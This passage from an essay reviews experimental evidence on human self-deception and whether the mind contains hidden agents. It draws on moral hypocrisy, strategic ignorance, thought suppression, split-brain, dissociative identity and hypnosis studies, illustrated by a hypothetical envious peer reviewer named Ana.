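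*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) describes a series of experiments in which the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues used a coin to create a similar excuse. Participants had to divide two tasks between themselves and a stranger, who would never know that they had made the choice. One task offered a raffle ticket for $30, and the other was dull and offered nothing. At first, 16 of 20 participants gave themselves the better task, and they rated the morality of this choice at only 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 9.

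In a later version, the experimenters mentioned that most people thought it fairest to give both sides an equal chance, and left a coin in the room. Half the participants flipped it. Nine of the ten who did got the better task, and a fair coin would favor that many or more only about 1% of the time. Those who flipped the coin rated their choice at 7.11, while those who didn't rated theirs at 3.56.

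Batson's team labelled the sides of the coin, one for each way of assigning the tasks, in case people had confused themselves about which side meant what, and secretly watched. The results hardly changed. People who saw the coin go against them and took the better task anyway rated themselves at 5.56, while those who took it without flipping rated themselves at 3.89. Putting a mirror in the room had more effect than the labels, and people who flipped the coin no longer won more often than chance would predict. But when the experimenters left out the reminder about fairness, some of the cheating came back even with the mirror, and 4 of 14 people decided that giving themselves the better task was the most moral choice.

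*Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* (Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange, 2019) repeated the coin flip online with 1,151 people in three studies. The better task was five minutes of arithmetic, and the worse was twenty minutes.

| Study | People who used the coin or randomiser | Share who then took the better task |
|---|---|---|
| Batson's team | 10 | 90% |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin | 101 | 68% |
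| Dong and colleagues, computer randomiser | 233 | 88% |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin | 242 | 69% |

The effect is therefore real, but with ordinary coins it is smaller than it appeared in Batson's study, where ten people flipped the coin. If everyone really tossed a fair coin, nearly 40% of the losers must have reported a win.

Someone who looks at a labelled coin and overrides the result can see all the relevant information. She wants both to get the better task and to think well of herself, and the toss gives her something to feel good about. Her middling score of 5.56 suggests that she partly knows what she did. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen tested two other explanations and found no support for either: that people cheat because they aren't thinking about any standard of fairness, and that the honest winners account for the high ratings. But a one-agent explanation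 doesn't need either to be true.

Sie doubts that the participants did anything wrong. Someone who finds a bracelet in the street doesn't have to toss a coin for it with the next person to arrive. Sie thinks that people who are told a principle is "moral" will judge themselves by it even if they don't normally follow it. If so, some participants were confused about what fairness required and had no selfish motive to disown.

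A related finding has replicated less well. Valdesolo and DeSteno (2007) found that people forgive members of their own group more readily than outsiders. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, repeated the test with 610 people in arbitrary groups and then with 606 Democrats and Republicans. A database of replications, FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, records the attempt as a failure. Because the study concerned how people judge others, this failure is only indirect evidence against the coin-flip experiments.

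### Choosing not to know

People can also keep a good opinion of themselves by not finding out how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked people to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. Of 19 people, 14 chose the equal split.

Another 32 people knew what they would earn themselves, but not whether the stranger's payments were the same as before or reversed. If they were reversed, taking $6 would also be better for the stranger. Each person could find out for free by clicking a button, but 14 didn't. In the 16 pairs where the payments were the same as before, 10 people took the $6. Hiding the stranger's payments until people clicked the button had raised the share of selfish choices from 26% to 63%.

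This result has held up well. Vu and colleagues (2023) combined experiments with more than 6,000 participants and found that about 40% avoided such information. Generosity was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when they had it from the start.

Some people stay ignorant without trying to avoid information. Grossman (2014) varied which option required a click. When people had to click to learn the stranger's payments, 45% stayed ignorant. That fell to 25% when both options required a click, and to 3% when people had to click to stay ignorant. Laziness and inattention explain part of this pattern. A hidden agent might also avoid a click that would reveal it, so the experiment is evidence only against a hidden agent that doesn't try to avoid detection.

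These people have no secret knowledge of what the stranger will get, because that information is only in the computer. They know that the answer might be unwelcome, which is enough to make even a person with an undivided mind prefer not to look. Ana could protect herself the same way by never opening the spreadsheet of her past scores.

### Goals without awareness

In *The automated will*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001) claimed to show that people can pursue a goal without knowing it. They *primed* some students with a word puzzle containing words about achievement, such as "strive", and gave the others a puzzle with neutral words. The primed students did better on later puzzles. In another experiment, 57% of the primed students kept working after a voice over an intercom told them to stop, compared with 22% of the others.

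One would expect an aim to persist in this way. Hassin, Bargh and Zimmerman (2009) also looked for flexibility. Their participants sorted cards by a rule that changed without warning, and those who had been primed adapted better to the change.

Harris and colleagues (2013) tried to repeat two of the 2001 experiments on performance. One replication, with 98 participants, found no effect, and the averages differed slightly in the opposite direction from the original. The other, with 66 participants and a five-minute delay, which had strengthened the original effect, also found none. Doyen and colleagues (2012) had already failed to replicate a well-known related experiment, which had reported that words about old age made students walk more slowly. They found no such effect in 120 people when they timed the walking with infrared beams. In a further experiment, they found slower walking with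 a stopwatch only when the experimenter holding it expected the effect.

Weingarten and colleagues (2016) combined 133 studies that primed people with words and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was larger when the words concerned a goal that people valued. Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, so the true effect may be smaller. Some priming of goals may be real, but the dramatic early results are not reliable enough to base a theory of the divided mind on.

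Philosophers also disagree about what the research would show if it were sound. In 2016, Funkhouser and Barrett argued that self-deception can be both unconscious and strategic, and Doody replied that the evidence doesn't establish this.

Doody's side has the stronger case so far. Most students would readily admit that they want to do well at a puzzle. They may not notice that a word has made them more eager, just as someone may not notice that the smell of bread has made her hungry, but the aim is their own and they have no reason to hide it. Even a perfect replication would not show what matters in Ana's case, which is a goal that includes keeping her from finding out about it.

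Talbott thinks the bias is intentional, largely because self-deceivers are so resourceful in resisting the suggestion that a wish lies behind their belief. In his commentary on Mele's article, he conceded that nobody was close to designing a decisive experiment. One reason, according to another commentary, is that people probably deceive themselves most actively about very upsetting news, which researchers can't ethically deliver to volunteers.

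### White bears

Suppressed thoughts are said to come back stronger, which sounds like resistance. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues began this line of research with *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (1987). They asked 34 students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes and to ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. Students told not to think of one still did so more than once a minute. When they were then told to think of white bears, they did so more often than students who had been free to think of them from the start. This later increase is called *rebound*.

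The students had no reason to care about white bears, so no part of them can have had a stake in bringing the thought back. Wegner's explanation, set out in full in 1994, is that suppression takes two processes. One is an effortful search for something else to think about. The other checks whether the unwanted thought is returning, which takes very little effort but keeps the thought easy to bring to mind. When someone is tired or busy, the search weakens but the checking continues, so the thought returns more often.

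The checking process runs outside a person's awareness and looks for the thought she is trying to suppress. It isn't an opponent, because it runs as a result of her decision to suppress the thought and serves no goal apart from hers. Wegner and Erber (1992) produced the predicted failure in a word-association task under time pressure, where people who were trying *not* to think of a word said it more often than people who were trying to think of it.

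Surroundings also affect whether a suppressed thought returns. Someone who avoids thinking of white bears by looking at the lamp, then the door, then the carpet may turn all three into reminders. In the 1987 work, rebound was weaker if people always thought of a red Volkswagen instead. Wegner and colleagues later found that it was also weaker if people suppressed the thought while watching one set of slides and were free to think of it while watching another. Ordinary memory depends on surroundings in this way, but an opponent that wanted the thought to return would have no obvious reason to wait for the original slides.

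Two meta-analyses partly support this account. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) combined 28 controlled studies and found a small to moderate rebound, but no general increase in the thought while people were suppressing it. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020) found rebound whether or not people had something else to keep in mind, but an increase during suppression only when they did, as Wegner's theory predicts. Rebound may also reflect boredom in the usual comparison group, which has already spent several minutes thinking about white bears.

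If Ana resolved not to think about her rival's success while reviewing his paper, Wegner's theory predicts that she would think about it most when she was in a hurry. But the theory is hard to apply to her actual situation. The students knew exactly what they were avoiding because someone had told them, whereas Ana has never decided to suppress her envy, so it is unclear what would have started the checking process.

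### Training people to suppress fears

In other experiments, people are told to stop a thought each time a reminder appears, instead of avoiding it for minutes. Anderson and Green (2001) taught people pairs of words, then showed them the first word of some pairs and told them to keep the second out of mind. The more often people did this, the worse they later remembered the second word. Bulevich and colleagues (2006) failed to find this effect in three experiments, though a meta-analysis by Stramaccia and colleagues (2021) found a modest effect in healthy people.

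In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) tried the method on real worries. They recruited 120 adults in 16 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person listed hopes, neutral events and fears about the future, and gave each a reminder word. Over three days of online training, 61 people practised blocking out some of their fears, and the other 59 practised on neutral events. When they saw a reminder word, they had to bring the event to mind briefly and then stop thinking about it, without distracting themselves.

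Suppressed fears became less vivid and less frightening, and people remembered them less well. Only one person in the study recalled the suppressed events in more detail afterwards. Six of the 61 people who had suppressed fears found some of them more vivid, but events that nobody had suppressed became more vivid about as often. People who had suppressed fears also reported better mental health than the comparison group, and some of the benefit, particularly for depression, remained three months later. Those with worse symptoms at the start tended to benefit more.

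These fears mostly faded. If a part of the mind was keeping them alive, it largely failed to bring them back within three months. The simplest explanation is that a memory weakens when a person repeatedly stops herself from retrieving it, though facing each fear briefly, dozens of times, may also have made it less alarming. Participants rated their own mental health, and those who had practised suppressing their fears may have expected to feel better. They had also listed their fears themselves, whereas a disowned motive is one that a person does not acknowledge. The study is therefore good evidence that deliberate suppression need not backfire, but it reveals very little about hidden agents.

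A version of the experiment for Ana would have to measure her envy without asking her about it. Researchers could record the gap between her scores for her rival and for strangers, train her to stop thoughts about him whenever she saw a reminder of his work, and then measure the gap again. If her envy faded, the gap should shrink and stay small. If a checking process kept the envy accessible, the gap should grow when she reviewed in a hurry. If the envy acted as an opponent, it could let the scores recover and do its damage elsewhere, so the researchers should also record how late she submits her reports and her confidential comments to the editor.

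## Evidence from brain studies, patients and therapy

The laboratory studies of self-deception found people who denied an aim, but no second agent that held it. Defenders of the divided mind often point instead to brain scans, neurological patients, psychiatric diagnoses and therapy, where a division might be easier to see. These cases involve money, surgery, trauma or hypnosis, so even if one convincingly showed a divided mind, it would take a further argument to show that Ana's mind is divided too.

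### Two reward systems or one

In 2004, Samuel McClure and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum and a larger one paid at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the earlier one was available that day, in two weeks or in a month. Several areas that respond to rewards, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when people could have money that day. Other areas, at the side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex, were about equally active whatever the delay. When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, the second group of areas was more active than the first. McClure's team concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one. Fudenberg and Levine cited early imaging work of this kind in support of their two-self model.

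A single system could produce much of this pattern. Suppose $20 today is worth $20 to someone, and $20 in two weeks is worth only $15. A brain area that tracks value will respond more strongly when the money is available today. McClure's team tried to remove the effect of value, but assumed that people discount money at a constant 7.5% a week. At that rate, $20 in two weeks is worth about $17. The correction would have been too small for anyone with a strong present bias, which the two systems were supposed to explain.

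In 2007, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher used a different design, scanning 10 people as they chose between $20 now and a larger sum later. Only the later offer changed. From each person's choices, they worked out how much each later offer was worth to that person, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with this value. They found it in the striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, largely the areas McClure's team had assigned to the impatient system. A system that valued only immediate money should not respond more to $60 next month than to $30 next month.

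*An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making* (Kable and Glimcher, 2010) found that activity in these areas followed the value of both immediate and delayed rewards. It also found that people discount rewards relative to the soonest one on offer, even if that one is weeks away. This counts against the theory of an impatient system that responds mainly to immediate rewards, because such a system should have little influence when no reward is available for weeks. *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* (Glimcher, Kable and Louie) describes an experiment in which 10 people each made at least 576 choices. Its results also contradicted models of inner conflict.

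Evidence from much larger samples now favours the single value signal. In *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, including Kable (2026), combined 80 imaging studies with 3,235 participants. Of the 24 studies that looked for activity related to value, 15 found it near the same point in the striatum. If there were two competing systems, reward areas should be more active when people take the early money, and control areas when they wait, but neither pattern appeared reliably. The clearest result for patient choices was in the motor cortex, probably because most of the studies behind it had people choose the later reward with their middle finger and the earlier one with their index finger.

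The meta-analysis partly supports McClure's basic observation. In four of nine studies, part of the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when an immediate reward was available, but a model with a single value signal also predicts this. The meta-analysis located effects without measuring their size, and it covered only choices about money.

The areas associated with self-control still matter. Kapetaniou and Soutschek, in *Beyond impulse control*, describe experiments in which magnetic stimulation of the side of the prefrontal cortex made people choose delayed rewards less often. They suggest that the area keeps the value of a distant reward in mind, rather than restraining a desire for the near one, because patient people tend to have better working memory but do not do much better on tests of stopping an impulse. Some researchers also question the single value signal. Le Houcq Corbi and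 Soutschek, in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, report that activity in the reward system depends on how a person compares the options. Someone who compares amount with amount and delay with delay may never calculate an overall value for each option.

Even if the brain had two reward systems, they would be a better model of the dieter than of Ana, because everyone in the scanner knew that they wanted both to get money soon and to get more of it. A scan of Ana would be hard to interpret. If her striatum responded when she rejected her rival's paper, she might be pleased at his failure or just glad to have finished the review.

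### Patients with a divided brain

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite side of a person's view and mainly controls the opposite hand. The left hemisphere usually controls speech.

In the classic split-brain experiments, which began in the 1960s, patients said they had seen nothing when a picture appeared on the left, yet their left hands could pick out the matching object. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes a patient called Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but could not explain why. In another experiment, he had to name a digit shown on his left. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to indicate a higher or lower number, and he eventually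 gave the right answer. This looks like one agent helping another, though de Haan and colleagues point out that a single agent who knew the number but struggled to name it could do the same.

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga ran the experiment most relevant to Ana. As he explains on a Planetary Society web page, a patient saw a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, then pointed to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had no information about the snow, so the patient gave a plausible but wrong reason for choosing the shovel.

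In an interview for MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* (2017), Gazzaniga says that "we do that all day long", turning impulses from separate systems into a story that fits. If he is right, Ana could sincerely explain her 4 by the sample size without any access to its real cause. But the patient's false explanation came from missing information. Both hands were doing what the experimenter had asked, and no part of the patient was trying to hide the snow scene.

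### Whether surgery creates two agents

Yair Pinto, Edward de Haan and colleagues tested two split-brain patients for *Split brain* (2017). Both could tell that something had appeared anywhere in view, and roughly where, whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or aloud. On the classic account, they should have been able to respond to something on the left only with the left hand, and to something on the right only with the right hand or in words. But they couldn't compare a picture on one side with a picture on the other. One patient matched pictures better when they were on the left and named them better when they were on the right, regardless of how he responded.

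*The Split-Brain Phenomenon Revisited* (2017) concludes that a split-brain patient is one conscious agent whose visual perception is not integrated. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. They also allow that there might be two agents who have learned to coordinate. Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) favour a version of this second view, in which the hemispheres cue each other through signals such as tiny movements of the eyes or face, which could carry information between them without crossing the cut. Gazzaniga had once found that a patient's behaviour was less unified than it looked. He flashed "bow" to one hemisphere and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. One hemisphere had controlled the hand to draw the bow, and the other had then taken over to add the arrow, so the two words were combined only on the paper.

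Signals could also travel through deeper connections that surgeons leave intact, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. In De Haan's 2020 review, researchers from both sides of the dispute agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, published in 2026, still defends a form of dual consciousness.

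De Haan and colleagues propose asking the patient to choose one of four options and imagine the activity assigned to it. Researchers would then try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two agents choosing independently and at random would agree only about a quarter of the time, but two agents with the same memories and habits might often make the same choice. The test would also provide little evidence about aims, since two agents can choose different options and still want the same things. The hemispheres share a body and a bank account, so almost anything that benefits one benefits the other.

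The best evidence of conflicting aims is the "alien hand". *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know which clothes they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this may happen mainly soon after surgery. The patients describe a limb that misbehaves, not a second personality taking control. They can see what the hand is doing, so this is open conflict rather than a disowned motive. A hand can also carry out a habitual movement, such as taking the nearest shirt, without a plan.

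Ana's corpus callosum is intact, and recent research makes the comparison between her and split-brain patients even weaker. *No Disconnection Syndrome after Near-Complete Callosotomy* (2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely with one who still had the splenium, the section at the back. The three had the usual difficulties, but the fourth showed none on tests of vision, touch, spatial skill and language. In *Full inter-hemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), scans of patients with a few fibres left also showed activity coordinated widely across the two hemispheres. If such a small connection is enough, Ana is unlikely to be unaware of her envy because of missing wiring. A theory of a hidden agent would have to identify some other barrier and explain why information about the rival crosses it in only one direction.

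### Amnesia between identities

People with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, report at least two identities, often with gaps in memory between them. Sometimes neither identity reports remembering what happened to the other, and sometimes only one does. If the gaps were real losses of information, this would be the closest known example of two agents with separate knowledge in a brain that has not been surgically divided.

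Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested amnesia between identities in 11 patients, comparing them with 27 people without the disorder and 23 who pretended to have it. They used a concealed information task, which uses reaction times to detect recognition. Participants press one key for a few items they have just learned and another key for everything else. They tend to respond more slowly when one of the other items is a detail from their own life, because they recognise it. The patients did the task in an identity that reported amnesia for details another identity remembered. They said they didn't recognise these details, but their reaction times showed that they did.

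Other experiments had similar results. *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* reviews earlier work in which patients reported amnesia between identities for both neutral material and material about abuse. Early studies suggested that this amnesia blocked deliberate recall but not memories that affect behaviour indirectly. Studies with more objective measures found that both kinds of memory transferred between identities.

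The patients may still have been sincere, because a memory can affect how fast someone presses a key and yet feel unfamiliar, or feel as if it belonged to someone else. Huntjens and colleagues recommended that the diagnosis describe the amnesia as a subjective experience. A patient's sincere "I don't remember" is then rather like Ana's sincere "I wasn't envious", because in both cases information can influence behaviour although the person denies having it. But a slow key press, like the sweating in Gur and Sackeim's voice experiment, serves no one's goals, and a trace of familiarity in an undivided memory could cause it.

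*Hierarchical consciousness* cites a brain study as evidence for separate observers. Patterns of brain activity differed between patients' identities, and trained actors could not reproduce the differences. This suggests that the patients were not simply acting, but it doesn't show how many agents a patient has. One person's brain activity also differs between calm and terror, and few people can produce real terror on request.

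The identities describe different aims. For example, one may want to talk about the past while another wants to forget it. But most of the evidence for these aims comes from what patients say in each identity, and the memory experiments show how far such reports can differ from what a person's mind contains.

### The hidden observer

The psychologist Ernest Hilgard thought hypnosis could divide consciousness in healthy people. In a classroom demonstration in the 1970s, he hypnotised a blind student and told him he was deaf. The student stopped reacting to loud noises. Hilgard then quietly asked him to raise a finger if some part of him could still hear, and the finger rose.

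Hilgard and his colleagues later studied pain. Highly hypnotisable people put a hand in ice-cold water after a suggestion that they would feel no pain, and said it hurt very little. When the experimenter addressed a hidden part of them, some reported much more pain. *Exploring the Role of Conscious and Unconscious Processes in Hypnosis* explains Hilgard's theory that one stream of consciousness obeys the hypnotist while another remains a "hidden observer".

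Nicholas Spanos and Erin Hewitt replied in 1980 that the experimenters' instructions had produced the observer. They told some highly hypnotisable people, as Hilgard had, that their hidden part would be more aware of the pain, and told others that it would be less aware. Each group's hidden part reported what the instructions implied, so in the second group it reported less pain than the person had reported earlier. An observer that registered the true level of pain should have given similar answers in both groups.

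A real observer might be suggestible too, as Hilgard's defenders could answer, but then its reports would be poor evidence of what it had observed. Spanos's result fits better with what *Elucidating unconscious processing with instrumental hypnosis* calls non-state theories, which explain hypnosis by ordinary factors such as motivation and willingness to comply. Someone who wants to be a good subject can turn her attention away from the pain, say honestly that it bothers her little, and then attend to it again when the experimenter asks in a different way. Similarly, the student may have heard everything but treated it as something to ignore until a question allowed him to respond.

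The hidden observer is odd evidence for a hidden agent in Ana, because it answers as soon as someone asks and has no aims of its own. If a part of Ana were like this, a friend could find out about the envy by asking that part. Spanos's experiment suggests that the friend should not trust the answer, because a question about a secretly jealous part might produce a jealous reply from anyone who wanted to cooperate.

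### Therapy that talks to parts

Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, encourages people to talk to their parts. According to *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention*, IFS treats each part as a sub-personality with its own motivations, thoughts and emotions, and considers no part bad. By 2022, more than 12,000 clinicians had trained in it. Sotala took his "protectors" from this therapy. An IFS therapist might ask Ana to notice the harshness she feels when she opens her rival's paper, and ask that harsh part what it fears would happen if it stopped. Ana might answer that everyone would forget her work.

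A few trials have compared IFS with other interventions. Shadick and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 79 people with rheumatoid arthritis to either an IFS-based programme or education about the disease. After nine months, the IFS group reported less pain and better physical function. A year later, it still reported less joint pain and had fewer symptoms of depression, but IFS had no lasting effect on anxiety or disease activity. Haddock and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned a few dozen female students with depression to either IFS or an established treatment (cognitive behavioural therapy or interpersonal therapy). Both groups improved, with no significant difference between them, though a trial this small could easily miss one.

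More recent research has focused on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The 2025 pilot study tried an online group version with people who had both PTSD and substance use problems. Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, studied 30 patients in a 16-week online programme to explore how the therapy might work. They describe IFS as grounded in compassion and mindfulness, and point to evidence that compassion-based therapies reduce the harsh self-judgement that keeps PTSD going. Small studies like these can show that patients accept a treatment and suggest what to measure next, but they can't show that it works better than another therapy. The arthritis trial remains better evidence of a benefit, although its comparison group received education rather than another psychotherapy.

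If compassion explains the improvement, the parts may not need to exist as separate agents. A child who is afraid of a monster may sleep better after her father asks it to leave, even though the monster doesn't exist. Talking to a harsh part might help Ana in the same way, because an ugly feeling is easier to look at when it seems to belong to something that means well. The students improved similarly with cognitive behavioural therapy, which points in this direction because that therapy deals with habits of thought and doesn't require negotiating with a sub-personality.

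In asking questions, therapists may also create some of what they seem to discover. Ana's answer about her forgotten work could be a true report of a long-hidden fear, or a plausible story she produced because somebody asked, like the patient's explanation of the shovel. The story would probably feel just as true to her.

A trial could test the role of parts more directly by giving two groups the same number of sessions and the same compassion exercises. One group would talk to parts, and the other would work with the same feelings without treating them as characters. Equal results would suggest that the characters add nothing. If the first group did better, talking to parts would be useful in therapy, but the parts could still be fictional. A more demanding trial would have some patients negotiate with a part they had identified and others with a part the therapist assigned at random. If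 parts are agents that control symptoms, negotiating with a randomly assigned part should have little effect.

Therapy can also help people without changing how divided they are. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* reports on the first randomised trial for dissociative identity disorder and related conditions, which did not use IFS. All 59 patients had individual therapy, and half also attended 20 group sessions about coping with dissociation. Everyday functioning improved in both groups, by 0.87 standard deviations with the sessions and 0.65 without them, but dissociative symptoms didn't improve in either. The results for the treatment are mixed, because almost a quarter of the patients dropped out and those without the extra sessions did better on symptoms of PTSD. But the trial shows that feeling and functioning better doesn't measure how many agents a person contains.

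### Separate information, shared aims

There is much better evidence for separation of information in the mind than for separation of aims. The best evidence comes from split-brain patients, in whom a picture can guide one hand even though they can't describe it. In people who haven't had this surgery, the separation looks partial, and it seems to affect what they can recognise or report more than what their minds have stored.

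To show separate aims, researchers would have to give two parts of a mind the same information and find that they still worked towards different results. Hardly any of this evidence meets that standard. The split-brain patient's two hands followed the same instructions, the hidden observer cooperated with the hypnotist, and the brain areas that seemed specific to immediate money turned out to respond to delayed money as well. The identities and the therapeutic parts do profess different aims, but usually in answer to someone's questions. Only the alien hand acts against the person's wishes without prompting, and patients themselves complain about it.

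The best-supported possibility is therefore that information about the real cause of Ana's low score never reaches her explanation of it. This can happen without any part of her removing the information on purpose.
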